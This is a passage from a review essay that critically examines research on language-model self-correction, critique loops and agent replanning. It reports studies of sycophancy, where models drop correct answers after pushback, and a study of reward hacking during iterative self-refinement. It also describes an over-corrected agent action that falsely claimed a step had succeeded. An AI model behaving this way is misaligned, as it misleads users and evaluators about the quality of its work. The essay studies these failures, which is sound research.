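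Feedback can look like self-correction when it states a requirement that the first prompt left unclear, as in the original tests of Self-Refine. One task, CommonGen-Hard, calls for a text that uses 20 to 30 given concepts, and the score is the share of concepts it covers. The first prompt did not make clear that the text had to include all of them, but the feedback step had the model look for missing ones. Self-Refine raised coverage from 44.0% to 67.0%. When *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* repeated the test with GPT-3.5, coverage rose from 53.0% to 61.1%. Adding one sentence to the first prompt, with the word "ALL" in capitals, raised coverage to 81.8% in a single call. Self-correction with this prompt used seven calls and lowered coverage to 75.1%.

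A request for reasoning can have the same effect. *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues, 2024) defended self-correction against the 2023 results. In one of its tests, GPT-3.5 scored 75.35% on CommonSenseQA when it answered without explaining itself. When it then reviewed its answers, giving its reasons before its verdict, the score rose to 75.92%. Asking for reasons in the first prompt, with no review, also produced 75.92%.

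The same question applies to much larger gains. *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Self-Thought, in which the model restates the task as a template of variables, constraints and problem type, and then answers again without criticising its first answer. One round raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 38.8% to 87.8% on the Game of 24 and from 55% to 100% on sorting words. The model sees its first answer when it writes the template, but the template describes the task rather than an error, so the model could probably write it before answering. The gain should therefore be measured against a first attempt that starts with the template.

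Reasoning models already analyse a problem before they answer, and they gained less from Self-Thought, which fits this explanation. Averaged over five tasks, Self-Thought raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 30% to 54%, but o3-mini's only from 73% to 78% and DeepSeek-R1's only from 69% to 72%. The reasoning models also started higher, so they had less room to improve.

### Unfinished and malformed answers

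A blank answer usually scores zero, so a second try that produces any answer can only help. *IterSynth* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on a web-search agent with 8 billion parameters. When the agent gave a final answer that did not address the question, the system sampled that step once more, without a critique. The agent could then give a different answer or continue searching.

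| Benchmark | No retry | One retry of unattempted answers |
|---|---|---|
| xBench-DeepSearch 2510 | 37.0% | 46.0% |
| BrowseComp | 25.7% | 30.9% |
| BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | 49.1% | 55.4% |

The study's main comparison with other agents uses the higher figures, which give the agent an average of 50.7% over five benchmarks, 4.2 points ahead of the best earlier agent of its size. With the lower figures for these three benchmarks, its average falls to 46.6%, against 46.5% for the earlier agent, so one retry of unattempted answers accounts for nearly all of the lead.

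Unfinished runs are common on long tasks. Wu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a standard search agent with a 64,000-token limit. The two models reached the limit before answering in roughly 60% of runs on 100 BrowseComp questions, and in 27% and 30% of runs on xBench-DeepSearch 2510. A replanning loop could produce a large gain on such tasks just by making the agent stop and answer.

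How unfinished runs are scored also matters. Simhadri's agents had at most seven tool steps per run. On HotPotQA, an unfinished run counted as a blank, but on FEVER it counted as "not enough information", which is one of the three possible labels and sometimes the correct one. An agent could therefore be marked correct on FEVER without finishing, and a retry that did finish could replace a correct default with a wrong answer.

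Revision can also damage an answer's format. In experiments by Wan and colleagues, o3-mini's score on the Game of 24 fell from 86.7% to 0% with a method that checks answers against a list of yes/no questions, but it scored 87.5% on word sorting with the same method. Wrongly formatted answers seem a more likely cause of the zero than a separate reasoning error on every problem, though the scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

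Experimenters can separate finishing an answer from correcting one by adding a retry in which they ask the agent only for a complete answer in the required format. Counting missing answers separately from wrong ones also helps.

### Loops that never run

Mirzaei's 1.5B model approved all of its own first answers, which reduced Reflexion to a single attempt. The 3B model approved 77% of its first answers on GSM8K and 31% on MATH-500, so the loop ran only on the rest.

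The smaller model's loop never ran, but a reader could not have told this from the scores. On GSM8K, the idle version of Reflexion at 1.5B scored 74.0%, which was 3.9 points above a vote that used the same compute. That was the best result of the seven methods relative to compute, although the lead was within the margin of error. The forced version scored 71.3%, which was below the vote matched to its own compute. A different judging prompt might have made the model reject more of its answers.

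Mirzaei recommends that every study of such a method report how often the loop runs. The share of answers that change is just as useful to report, because a loop can run for several rounds without changing the answer.

The opposite can also happen when the baseline already does what the method adds. *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026) tested a coding agent that prepares and runs engineering simulations. The agent completed 106 of 110 tasks both with and without an added instruction to reflect on the files before running the solver. The paper attributes this to current coding agents rereading and revising their work unprompted. However, the agent failed only four tasks without the instruction, so the test could not have shown much of a gain.

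### Pressure to change an answer

A request to review an answer can imply that the answer is wrong. If the model then changes answers indiscriminately, some wrong ones will become right. For example, a model that answers 40% of yes/no questions correctly will score 60% if it reverses every answer. An experimenter who challenges only the wrong answers will see corrections and no new errors, even if the model would have changed right answers just as readily.

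In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) ran the FlipFlop experiment, in which ten models answered classification questions and were then challenged, whether they were right or wrong. On average, the models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 points. When a model's reply to the challenge contained no clear answer, the experimenters asked for a final one, so missing answers explain little of the drop. The wording of the challenge mattered a lot. "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered accuracy by 22.9 points and "Are you absolutely certain about that?" by 7.2, though neither gives any information about the question.

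All ten models changed wrong answers more often than right ones, so the changes were not random. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. But 88.4% of its initial answers were right, so even if every wrong answer it changed had become right, it would have gained about 3.5 percentage points and lost about 9.2.

Small models still behave this way. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), pushback led a Qwen model and a Llama model to switch to a wrong answer in 41.8% and 43.1% of the cases where they had been right. The same kinds of pushback led them to the right answer in only 12.5% and 14.0% of the cases where they had been wrong.

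Frontier models vary more in their response to challenges. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) challenged four models' answers to 200 reasoning and mathematics questions. Some models changed correct answers and others kept them, and their initial accuracy did not explain the difference.

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Each test replayed a question, an answer and one line of pushback, then asked the model to answer again. The control was identical but omitted the pushback. This control matters because models also change their answers when simply asked again. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so up to 26% of the time, depending on the condition.

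On moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38.1 points more often than in the control when the user voiced the opposite opinion, but only 4.7 points more often after a mild challenge that offered no opinion. Haiku 4.5 reacted more to the mild challenge (21.7 points) than to the opinion (13.1 points), and Opus 5 reacted to neither. A model's response to one form of critique therefore does not reliably predict its response to another. Counting changed answers also does not show whether a model rechecked its work. On arithmetic problems, one model redid the calculation and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work.

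This pressure can arise without a user. Wan and colleagues found that one round of Reflexion lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the Game of 24 from 84.7% to 50.0%. The model corrected wrong answers on 6.1% of the problems and replaced correct answers with wrong ones on 40.8%.

Neutral wording can remove much of the harm from prompts that ask a model to review its answer, but there is little evidence that it improves accuracy. In an example from Liu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 correctly chose "field" when asked where to find a snake in tall grass, then switched to "tropical forest" after a prompt to find problems with its answer and improve it. It kept "field" when the prompt asked whether the answer was the most appropriate one. With neutral prompts and no random sampling, GPT-3.5 gained at most 0.6 points on CommonSenseQA, or about seven questions. A "find problems" prompt had halved its accuracy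 in the 2023 study, although that experiment also used random sampling. In the same study, neutral prompts did not help other models. When the prompt only asked for verification, GPT-4-Turbo lost half a point on GSM8K and Llama-2 lost about 20.

### Placebo critiques

A placebo critique has the form of a real one without the useful content. In the revenue task, the planner might receive a note about time zones, written for another plan, instead of the note about cancelled orders. If the revised plans improve just as much, the critique's content did not matter. *SRPO* (2026), which trains models on their own reflections, describes two such controls. One swaps reflections between problems, which preserves their length and style, and the other shuffles the words within each sentence.

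*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) applied the idea to three coding models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The test covered 290 cases in which eight earlier attempts had all failed. Each condition allowed four new programs per case, and a case counted as solved if one of them passed both the public tests and a hidden set. The last two conditions used the same layout and number of bullet points. The counts below were calculated from the published totals and differences.

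| What the model saw | Cases solved |
|---|---|
| Task only | 26 |
| Failed program | 8 |
| Failed program and generic advice (placebo) | 11 |
| Failed program and facts from the failed tests | 26 |

The test facts beat the placebo by 15 cases, which suggests that the models used the content of the facts. But fresh attempts without any feedback did equally well, so the facts only made up for the harm done by showing the failed program. Both comparisons are needed to see that the models could use the feedback but did no better with it than with fresh attempts. The advantage over the placebo reversed in a small separate sample, so that comparison needs repeating.

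*Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) turns this lesson into a two-step test. Feedback must first beat a baseline with no feedback, then a placebo of the same form. On 40 hard cases, prompts with error patterns learned from earlier failures led to 10 solutions, and the placebo led to 12. The patterns failed the second step, although a difference of two cases does not show that the placebo was better.

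The content of the evidence made a clearer difference in *REFLEX* (2026), where a critic looks at an image of how the current solution to a control task behaved. With the correct image, the system reached its target score in 5.5 model calls on average. It needed 9.5 calls with a blank image and 14.7 with an image from a different solution, so misleading evidence was worse than none. All three versions reached the target in all ten runs, so the correct image reduced the number of calls but had little effect on the final result.

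Comparing a critique with a bare verdict also helps, because it shows how much the critique adds beyond saying that the response is wrong. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) planted factual errors in responses and tested whether Gemini 3 Flash could fix them. It succeeded 81.7% of the time without feedback, 84.9% when told only that the response was wrong, and 90.9% when told what was wrong. The model that gave the feedback had planted the errors itself, so these figures show how much an accurate critique helps, but not whether a model can write one unaided.

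Real critiques are often inaccurate. *Honest Lying* (2026) examined Reflexion agents in 16 household tasks where they had become stuck. None of their 121 reflections named the correct object. The paper attributes this to feedback limited to success or failure, which leaves the agent to invent a cause. Invented diagnoses were less common in programming, where unit tests show which input failed. But the agents failed all 16 tasks, so the finding may not extend to tasks where they succeeded.

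Placebos can also reveal why feedback does harm. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied small agents that tend to repeat a tool call that has just failed. Most of this tendency disappeared when the record showed a different call failing. The agents were apparently copying the text of the failed call, much as Verma's coding models copied their failed programs.

The table lists a warning sign and a control for each effect.

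| Effect | Symptom | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-label stopping | Accuracy never falls from one round to the next | Let the agent decide when to stop, or give fresh attempts the same labels |
| Late instructions | Critiques of many different tasks repeat the same requirement | Put the requirement in the first prompt |
| Finished answers | Many of the repaired answers were blank, cut off or malformed | Add a retry that asks only for a complete answer, and count missing answers separately |
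| Loop that never runs | Token use is close to that of a single attempt | Record the number of rounds and changed answers, and run a forced version |
| Pressure to change | The model changes many answers, including right ones | Challenge right and wrong answers alike, and replay each case without the challenge |
| Critique without useful content | Critiques name the wrong fault, yet accuracy rises | Compare with a placebo of the same length and format, and with fresh attempts |

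## Critiquing a tool-use plan before it is carried out

Most agents write their plans in ordinary language, and no validator can prove that such a plan, like the one for the retail manager's question, leads to the right answer. Researchers therefore usually have another language model grade the plans. The grader makes mistakes and may use the same criteria as the critic that guided the revision, so a higher grade does not always mean a better plan.

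### How the Agent Planning Benchmark grades plans

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests planning separately from execution. Its 4,209 cases cover 22 domains, from spreadsheets to travel, and some include images or video. In 1,109 cases, the model receives a request and a list of tools, then writes a strategy and a complete sequence of tool calls without seeing any results. In another 900, it sees the first part of a run, including what each tool returned, and chooses the next one to three actions. The remaining 2,200 cases test how models handle irrelevant tools, broken tools and impossible requests.

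Whole plans are much harder for models than the next action alone. On 300 cases that 12 models attempted in both forms, the models averaged 42% on whole plans and 76% on the next action. In one case, a user wants to buy toy cars for three nephews so that each gets the same number. GPT-5's plan included a step to work out how many extra cars this would take, but then calculated the price from the original number.

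Gemini 3 Pro grades the answers using a reference solution for each case. It checks for six types of error: misunderstanding the goal, leaving the task unfinished, breaking a constraint, faulty logic, misusing a tool, and inventing tools or facts. An answer with none of these counts as correct, even if it uses a different approach from the reference.

Sun and colleagues found that the grader, when given reference solutions, agreed with human labels on 92.2% of 720 answers. The published rates imply that it passed 44 of 307 wrong answers (14%) and failed 12 of 413 right ones (3%). Without the reference solutions, agreement fell to 80.8%, and the grader passed 96 of the wrong answers (31%) and failed 42 of the right ones (10%). An agent in ordinary use has no reference solutions, so the second set of figures better indicates how well a strong critic could judge its plans.

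### Revising whole plans and single actions

Sun and colleagues tested revision on six open models with 30 to 241 billion parameters. Each model wrote an answer, reviewed it, and wrote a final version. One review prompt only asked for problems, while a guided prompt listed the benchmark's six error types. In two further conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the review and the original model revised its answer. The table shows the percentage of whole plans that the grader marked correct.

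| Model | First plan | Own review | Own review, error list | Claude's review | Claude's review, error list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-241B | 22.0 | 28.7 | 51.3 | 42.7 | 60.0 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 28.0 | 30.7 | 46.7 | 31.3 | 53.3 |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 9.3 | 15.3 | 22.0 | 36.0 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 29.3 | 35.3 | 58.0 | 43.3 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 31.3 | 26.7 | 51.3 | 38.0 | 56.7 |
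| Qwen3-VL-30B | 17.3 | 21.3 | 38.0 | 34.7 | 48.0 |

Unguided self-revision changed correctness by −4.7 to +6.7 points, averaging +3.4. The percentages are consistent with 150 cases per condition, which would make the largest of these gains ten plans. With the error list, correctness rose by 12.7 to 29.3 points, averaging 21.7. Sun and colleagues conclude that revision substantially improves whole plans, but when a model reviewed its own work, most of the improvement depended on the list.

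The results for next actions were quite different.

| Model | First answer | Own review | Own review, error list | Claude's review | Claude's review, error list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-241B | 79.3 | 72.7 | 72.0 | 82.0 | 81.3 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 67.3 | 68.0 | 66.7 | 70.7 | 70.0 |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 60.0 | 51.3 | 43.3 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 78.0 | 67.3 | 74.0 | 82.7 | 83.3 |
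| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.0 | 63.3 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 68.7 | 57.3 | 67.3 | 72.0 | 78.0 |

Unguided self-revision changed correctness by −11.3 to +0.7 points. With the error list, no model improved, and the smallest InternVL model lost 16.7 points.

Claude's reviews helped in almost every case, but they may have done more than point out errors. The prompt for whole plans included an instruction to suggest corrections, so Claude's reviews could contain parts of its own solution. Claude solved 64.1% of the full set of whole-plan cases by itself, while the best model with Claude's help reached 62.0% on the smaller set, so having Claude write the plan might work just as well. Claude also helped write many of the benchmark's tasks and reference plans, which may have given its reviews an advantage.

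The experiment did not compare revision with fresh attempts, which would have needed some random sampling because the six models ran without it.

### Over-correction

The losses on next actions are examples of over-correction, in which a review finds fault with a sound answer and the revision makes it worse. Sun and colleagues describe an agent that was comparing scientists' early predictions about AI and had collected them as text, such as "5-15 years" for Claude Shannon. The agent then proposed running a tool that turns such text into numbers, and the grader gave this action full marks.

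The review had found no error in the original action, only a supposed inefficiency. It then recommended skipping that tool to save time and treating "5-15 years" as 10. The revised action went straight to the final calculation, which introduced an unsupported value of 7.5 for Shannon's prediction and a false claim that the extraction had already succeeded.

This happened even though the guided prompt included instructions to endorse a valid action and not to over-correct. But the prompt also included a question about whether there were better alternatives. Strict grading may account for some of the losses. The grader was instructed to treat any doubt about a next action as an error, so a workable but unusual alternative could have failed.

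Sun and colleagues suggest that next actions benefit less from reflection because they are short decisions already based on tool results. Starting accuracy could explain much of the contrast more simply. When Qwen3-VL-30B reviewed its own work without the list, its accuracy rose 4.0 points on whole plans and fell 11.3 points on next actions. It had started with 17% of its whole plans and 69% of its next actions right. If its revisions repaired 9% of wrong answers and spoiled 21% of right ones in both settings, they would produce roughly these changes. The published results give only net changes, so the actual rates could differ between the settings.

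Results also depended on who wrote the review. With Claude's reviews, none of the six models did worse on next actions, and the largest gain was 9.3 points. The models could evidently revise an action without making it worse when the review was good, so their own reviews were the main weakness.

One possible remedy is to decide in advance which answers to revise. Zhang tested a gate, a small classifier that selects answers for revision based on the first answer and signs of the model's confidence in it. On the yes/no questions in BoolQ, revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the answers selected by the gate raised it to 86.0%. But a gate can block useful revisions. On a test of causal reasoning, Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy stayed at 56.1% with the gate, although revising every answer would have raised it to 83.7%. Zhang calls the gate results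 exploratory. Training the gate requires labelled answers, though running it does not.

### Revising against the grader's own rubric

The large gains on whole plans are difficult to interpret because the reviewer is given the same list that is used to grade the plans. The model can therefore see which faults the grader will look for, although the list is not an answer key because it does not reveal the solution to any task.

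Some of the improvement is probably real. A reminder to cover every part of a request can lead a model to add a missing step, which makes the plan better. But the list also gives the model practical advice, such as not clicking on a screen element before it appears. That advice could have gone into the first prompt, and the experiment did not test putting it there.

Revision can also raise the grader's score for a plan without making the plan better. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) studied this problem using essays that one model both wrote and judged, while human raters scored them by the same criteria. The study treats a significant divergence between the two sets of scores as reward hacking, and found that repeated refinement alone can cause it. The likely reason, according to *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), is that optimisation favours the places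 where the judge and the real task differ, because scores are easiest to raise there.

A better test would guide the revision with one rubric and grade the result with another. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) did this with professional documents. A model revised each document for three rounds, either without a rubric or with one of two versions of a rubric learned from experts' comments. A separate reference rubric was used to score the results. On average, both versions of the learned rubric improved the documents more than revision without a rubric. This kind of guidance can therefore improve scores on a rubric the model has not seen. However, the experiment used first drafts that a model had deliberately written poorly, which left more room for improvement than ordinary drafts would.

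Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Eval*, used the same rubric to guide revisions and to score them. Coding agents completed 129 tasks reconstructed from real users' sessions, and a judge scored the results against the rubric. Other agents turned the weaknesses into instructions for a revision, which the judge scored in the same way. Scores rose by an average of 10.05 percentage points across 19 combinations of model and agent software. Shi and colleagues reasonably present this as evidence that the rubric provides useful guidance. It is even weaker evidence of self-correction than the planning experiment, because the coding agents received feedback on the faults in their own work, whereas the planning models received only a general list and had to find the faults themselves.

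### Carrying out the revised plans

Executing a plan measures its success independently of the plan's grade. Sun and colleagues ran models on 200 tasks from ToolSandbox, where an agent uses software tools in conversation with a user, and 200 from τ²-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations. They tested each model under three conditions: with no written plan, with its first plan, and with that plan revised once after a critique by Gemini 3 Pro. ToolSandbox scores each run out of 100 for how closely it matches the expected one. τ²-bench gives a reward for completing the task, averaged here on a scale from 0 to 1.

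| Benchmark and model | No plan | First plan | Revised plan | Plans judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox, GPT-4o | 76.3 | 79.2 | 83.3 | 61.5% to 84.5% |
| ToolSandbox, Qwen3-VL-235B | 80.7 | 79.1 | 84.6 | 75.5% to 88.0% |
| ToolSandbox, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.5 | 86.0 | 89.4 | 81.5% to 92.0% |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 35.0% to 65.5% |
| τ²-bench, Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 32.5% to 62.5% |
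| τ²-bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 43.0% to 83.5% |

The revised plans did better in all six comparisons when carried out, so their higher grades reflected some real improvement. But execution improved much less than the grades did. GPT-4o's judged plan correctness on τ²-bench rose by 30.5 percentage points, while its reward rose by 0.07, equivalent to 14 more completed tasks out of 200. For Qwen, writing a plan added 0.11 to the reward, and revising it added only 0.03.

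Plan grades and task rewards should differ somewhat, because an agent can recover from a flawed plan once it sees real tool results and can also fail to carry out a sound one. GPT-4o earned a reward of 0.56 with its first plans, although the grader accepted only 35% of them. But Gemini 3 Pro was both critic and grader, so some plans may also have improved only by its standards.

The critic in this test had access to ground truth. For τ²-bench, it received a valid reference sequence of actions and the criteria for success. For ToolSandbox, it received the milestones that a successful run should reach and specifications of the environment's state. Sun and colleagues instructed the critic not to reveal actions, tool arguments or solution steps. It returned a grade, the types of error it had found, and an explanation. The model that revised the plan was never given the ground truth itself.

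The answer key still influenced the revision. A model can learn from a grade alone whether its plan needs changing, which helps it avoid over-correcting a right plan. An explanation can also show where the error is without quoting the solution. For the retail manager's plan, a critic with the answer might write that the plan ignores a condition on which orders count. The grading results suggest that having the answer key was a substantial advantage, since the same Gemini model accepted 31% of wrong answers without reference solutions and 14% with them.

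The experiment shows that models can use an accurate critique to write a plan that works better in practice, as GPT-4 did with the validator's critiques on Blocksworld. It does not show that they can produce such a critique without help, and it does not compare revision with writing a new plan using the same amount of compute.

### When the critic runs out of objections

In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025) studied a revision loop on TEACh, a collection of household tasks performed by people controlling a simulated robot. They used 100 episodes containing 1,408 actions. A critic reviewed each action sequence line by line, marked actions to remove, and described any that were missing. A planner then made the changes. The loop stopped when the critic had no more objections, which is a common stopping rule, or after five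 rounds.

The researchers labelled the faulty actions by hand to measure the critic's recall (the share of faulty actions it flagged) and precision (the share of flagged actions that were faulty). The table compares a single review with the full loop, in which the same model was also the planner.

| Critic | Recall, one review | Precision, one review | Recall, loop | Precision, loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
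| o4-mini | 80% | 93% | 88% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 74% | 90% | 89% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 74% | 85% | 75% | 89% |
| Fixed rules | 22% | 71% | – | – |

These are good results for critics that had no answer key and could not see the simulated house. However, the sequences came from people, and models tend to be better at correcting errors in text they didn't write than in their own. Many of the faults were only inefficiencies, such as picking up a remote control while cooking, and would not have stopped the robot from finishing. The labels also depended on judgement about which actions were necessary.

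After one round, 62% of sequences needed no further changes, rising to 89% after two rounds and 96.5% after three. Hariharan and colleagues describe this as convergence and suggest that most defects are simple enough to find in one pass. But these figures show only when the changes stopped, not whether the final plan was right.

When paired with itself, DeepSeek-R1 never flagged a sound action but missed about a third of the faulty ones. If a plan has two faulty actions and the critic has an independent 68% chance of catching each, it will miss at least one 54% of the time. If the critic also gives the same verdict whenever it rereads an action, more rounds won't help, and over half of such plans will settle with a fault still in them. Plans would settle even sooner with a critic that approved every action.

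The study's mathematical argument does not close this gap. It assumes that a round of revision does not increase the number of errors on average, and concludes that the number shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each round. That doesn't follow, because a loop that changed nothing would satisfy the assumption without removing any errors. The assumption can also fail in individual cases. In one sequence for setting a dinner table, the robot placed a plate and then picked up a second one. The critic marked the second pick-up for removal, apparently mistaking it for a repeat of the first. A planner that followed this advice would leave the table a plate short, and the critic might then raise no further objections.

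A loop can also keep revising a plan that is already correct. If the prompt always asks for improvements, the critic can keep suggesting shortcuts like the one that spoiled the Shannon calculation. Checking whether a plan is correct, and not just that it has stopped changing, requires evidence from outside the loop, such as human labels or a completed task. Another model's grade can also serve if the experimenters measure and correct for that model's errors.

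## Replanning during a task, with feedback from the environment

An agent can get evidence from outside the loop by acting. If the retail agent runs a query and finds that one region records its amounts in cents, it can improve its plan even if it is bad at finding its own mistakes.

Acting also changes the agent's situation. A web agent that has filled in half a form can't always go back to a blank one, so it may have to plan from where it is. Some replanning is unavoidable in such tasks. The question is whether the later plans improve by more than the information from the environment would explain on its own.

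### DS-STAR: a plan that grows one step at a time

Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *DS-STAR*, describe a data-analysis agent from Google Cloud that works much like the hypothetical retail agent. It answers a question about a folder of files as follows:

1. An analyser writes and runs a short script for each file. The output, such as column names and data types, becomes the file's description.
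2. A planner writes a single first step, such as loading a file.
3. A coder turns the plan so far into a program, and ordinary software runs it. If the program crashes, a debugger rewrites it using the error message and the file descriptions.
4. A critic, called the verifier, reads the question, plan, code and output. It returns one of two verdicts, "sufficient" or "insufficient".
5. If the verdict is "insufficient", a router decides whether the plan is incomplete or contains a wrong step. The planner extends an incomplete plan by one step. If a step is wrong, the system deletes it along with everything after it, and the planner writes a replacement.
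6. The loop returns to the coder. It ends when the critic is satisfied or after 20 rounds.

The critic outputs a verdict without an explanation, so the planner has no written critique to work from. The planner receives the latest output, the file descriptions and the remaining plan, but not the deleted step. Nam and colleagues chose deletion because direct corrections tended to be overly complicated, and the router often flagged them again. Fixing a wrong step in DS-STAR is therefore more like resampling from partway through the plan than revising a draft, although the coder still receives the previous program.

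The main test was DABStep, a set of 450 questions about payment data in seven files. The organisers keep the correct answers on their server, so the loop had no access to an answer key. The table shows how many questions each version solved with Gemini 2.5 Pro, calculated from the published percentages.

| Version | Easy questions (of 72) | Hard questions (of 378) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 48 | 48 |
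| DS-STAR without file descriptions | 54 | 102 |
| Whole plan written at once, checked only by whether the code runs | 60 | 131 |
| Steps can be added but not replaced | 57 | 151 |
| Critic is Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model | 60 | 161 |
| Critic does not see the code or its output | 60 | 166 |
| Full DS-STAR | 63 | 171 |

The file descriptions made the largest difference, accounting for 69 hard questions. The agent collects these facts about the data before it plans, so a single attempt could use them equally well. One published example is a question about a merchant's transactions through "NexPay". ReAct, a standard agent that alternates between reasoning and acting, did not find NexPay in the data, assumed the question was flawed and dropped the condition. DS-STAR filtered on the card-scheme column, where the name appears, because it had a description of the payments file, not because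 it noticed an error.

The agent answered 20 more hard questions correctly when it could replace wrong steps, a gain of 5.3 percentage points. This is the closest the study comes to measuring correction, and Nam and colleagues conclude that fixing errors works better than building on flawed steps. However, the difference could be due to chance if the two versions are treated as independent samples. The experiment also has no version that replaces steps at random, so it can't separate the benefit of identifying wrong steps from the benefit of another attempt.

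The version that wrote the whole plan at once solved 40 fewer hard questions, but it also had no critic, so the drop combines the effects of planning step by step and of judging whether the plan is sufficient. Running without errors is weak evidence that a program is correct. Data Interpreter, an earlier agent, revises its plan using execution results and treats successful execution as proof of correctness. With the same model, it solved only 13 of the hard questions.

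The most informative result for self-correction is a minor one in the appendix. DS-STAR solved only five fewer hard questions and three fewer easy ones when the critic could no longer see the code or its output. Nam and colleagues present this as evidence that the critic's prompt is robust. It also suggests that the critic's verdicts depended little on evidence from the environment. Replacing the critic with an 8-billion-parameter model reduced the number of hard questions solved by only ten. The critic may only need to judge roughly whether the plan covers the question. In both tests, though, the planner still received the program's output, so evidence from the environment could still improve the plan through the planner.

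### Do harder questions need more correction?

Hard questions took an average of 5.6 rounds and easy ones 3.0. More than half of the easy questions needed only the initial plan, while 98% of the hard ones needed at least one further round. Accuracy rose, most consistently on the hard questions, as Nam and colleagues raised the limit from 5 to 10, 15 and 20 rounds.

A round in DS-STAR is not necessarily a revision, so this result may not show test-time scaling through replanning. The first plan contains one step, so a question that takes six operations may need five more rounds even if the agent never makes a mistake. When a run reaches the limit, the system answers from whatever plan it has, so a low limit cuts off long plans before they are complete. Raising the limit would then improve accuracy even for an agent that only adds steps. Neither the average number of rounds nor the accuracy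 curve separates added steps from replaced ones.

DS-STAR also cost more than ReAct. On ten development questions, it averaged 12.7 model calls and $0.23 per question, compared with 7.1 calls and $0.09 for ReAct. The same money would pay for two or three ReAct runs and a vote. ReAct solved only 38 of the hard questions, so a vote would probably not match DS-STAR. But ReAct also lacked the file descriptions, which a fair comparison would include.

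Information also mattered on KramaBench, where an agent must first find the relevant files among as many as 1,556. Supplying the right files raised DS-STAR's score from 44.7% to 52.6% and that of DA-Agent, a simpler agent, from 39.8% to 48.6%. The two gains were similar, although the agents plan differently.

An extended version of the system writes reports on open-ended questions. After a first draft, it looks for gaps, queries the data again and adds the results. A model judge preferred the revised report to the unrevised one in 68% of comparisons. Here too, each revision adds new query results, so the preference doesn't show that rereading alone would improve the draft.

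### Web agents: plans that look worse and work better

*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* tested replanning on 104 tasks on live websites. The planner, GPT-5 nano in the main experiment, writes a list of subgoals in English or in the formal language PDDL. An executor then clicks and types to complete each subgoal, and a checker model judges whether the subgoal was met. If a subgoal keeps failing, the planner receives the current page, the old plan and the history of actions. It decides whether the plan can be salvaged, then continues from the last successful subgoal or starts over. Each task allows one round of replanning.

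The revised plans were less like human ones. The table shows the percentage of steps in each category.

| | English, before | English, after | PDDL, before | PDDL, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human steps with an exact match in the plan | 60.6 | 56.1 | 67.7 | 59.0 |
| Human steps missing from the plan | 4.2 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 14.5 |
| Plan steps with no human counterpart | 29.4 | 35.0 | 15.4 | 15.4 |

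Yet the agent completed more subgoals and more tasks after replanning, an improvement the paper calls substantial. It attributes this to the planner writing steps that are easier to carry out once it has explored the site.

Similarity to a human plan is probably the wrong measure. The human plans describe the task under normal conditions, but a revised plan has to work around whatever blocked the first attempt. The replanning prompt also includes an instruction to omit completed steps when the old plan is worth saving. If the comparison used only the new list of steps, every completed step would count as missing, which may explain part of the increase from 2.2% to 14.5%.

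The gain in completed tasks could come from what the planner learned about the site, but also from the executor getting another chance to click the right things. That second chance could matter a great deal, because execution is the main weakness of these agents. Even with human-written plans, the GPT-5 nano agent completed only 36.4% of tasks. The study has no control that repeats the old plan with a fresh executor, which would show how much of the gain came from trying again. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest executor of the three models tested, gained very little from replanning, perhaps because better plans are of limited use to an agent that can't carry them out.

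The scoring may also have exaggerated the gain. GPT-5 nano checked the subgoals and judged the final result. Human reviewers agreed with 41 of 50 subgoal verdicts and 43 of 50 final ones. Running a failed task again creates another chance for GPT-5 nano to pass it by mistake.

### Replanning on the model's own answers

*ReHoPER* (Ahmadnia and Caragea, 2026) tested replanning without outside information, on reasoning problems with a fixed text. The model lists questions that would help to solve the problem, answers the first one it hasn't yet answered, and discards the rest. It then writes a new list that takes the answer into account. After each answer, it also predicts the answer to the original problem. The full method runs six independent paths of up to ten questions each and takes a majority vote over as many as 61 predictions.

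ReHoPER is named after receding-horizon control, an engineering method in which a controller plans several moves ahead, makes only the first, and plans again from the result. In a robot or a chemical plant, that result comes from the physical world, whereas ReHoPER replans from the model's own answer, which can be wrong with nothing outside the model to correct it.

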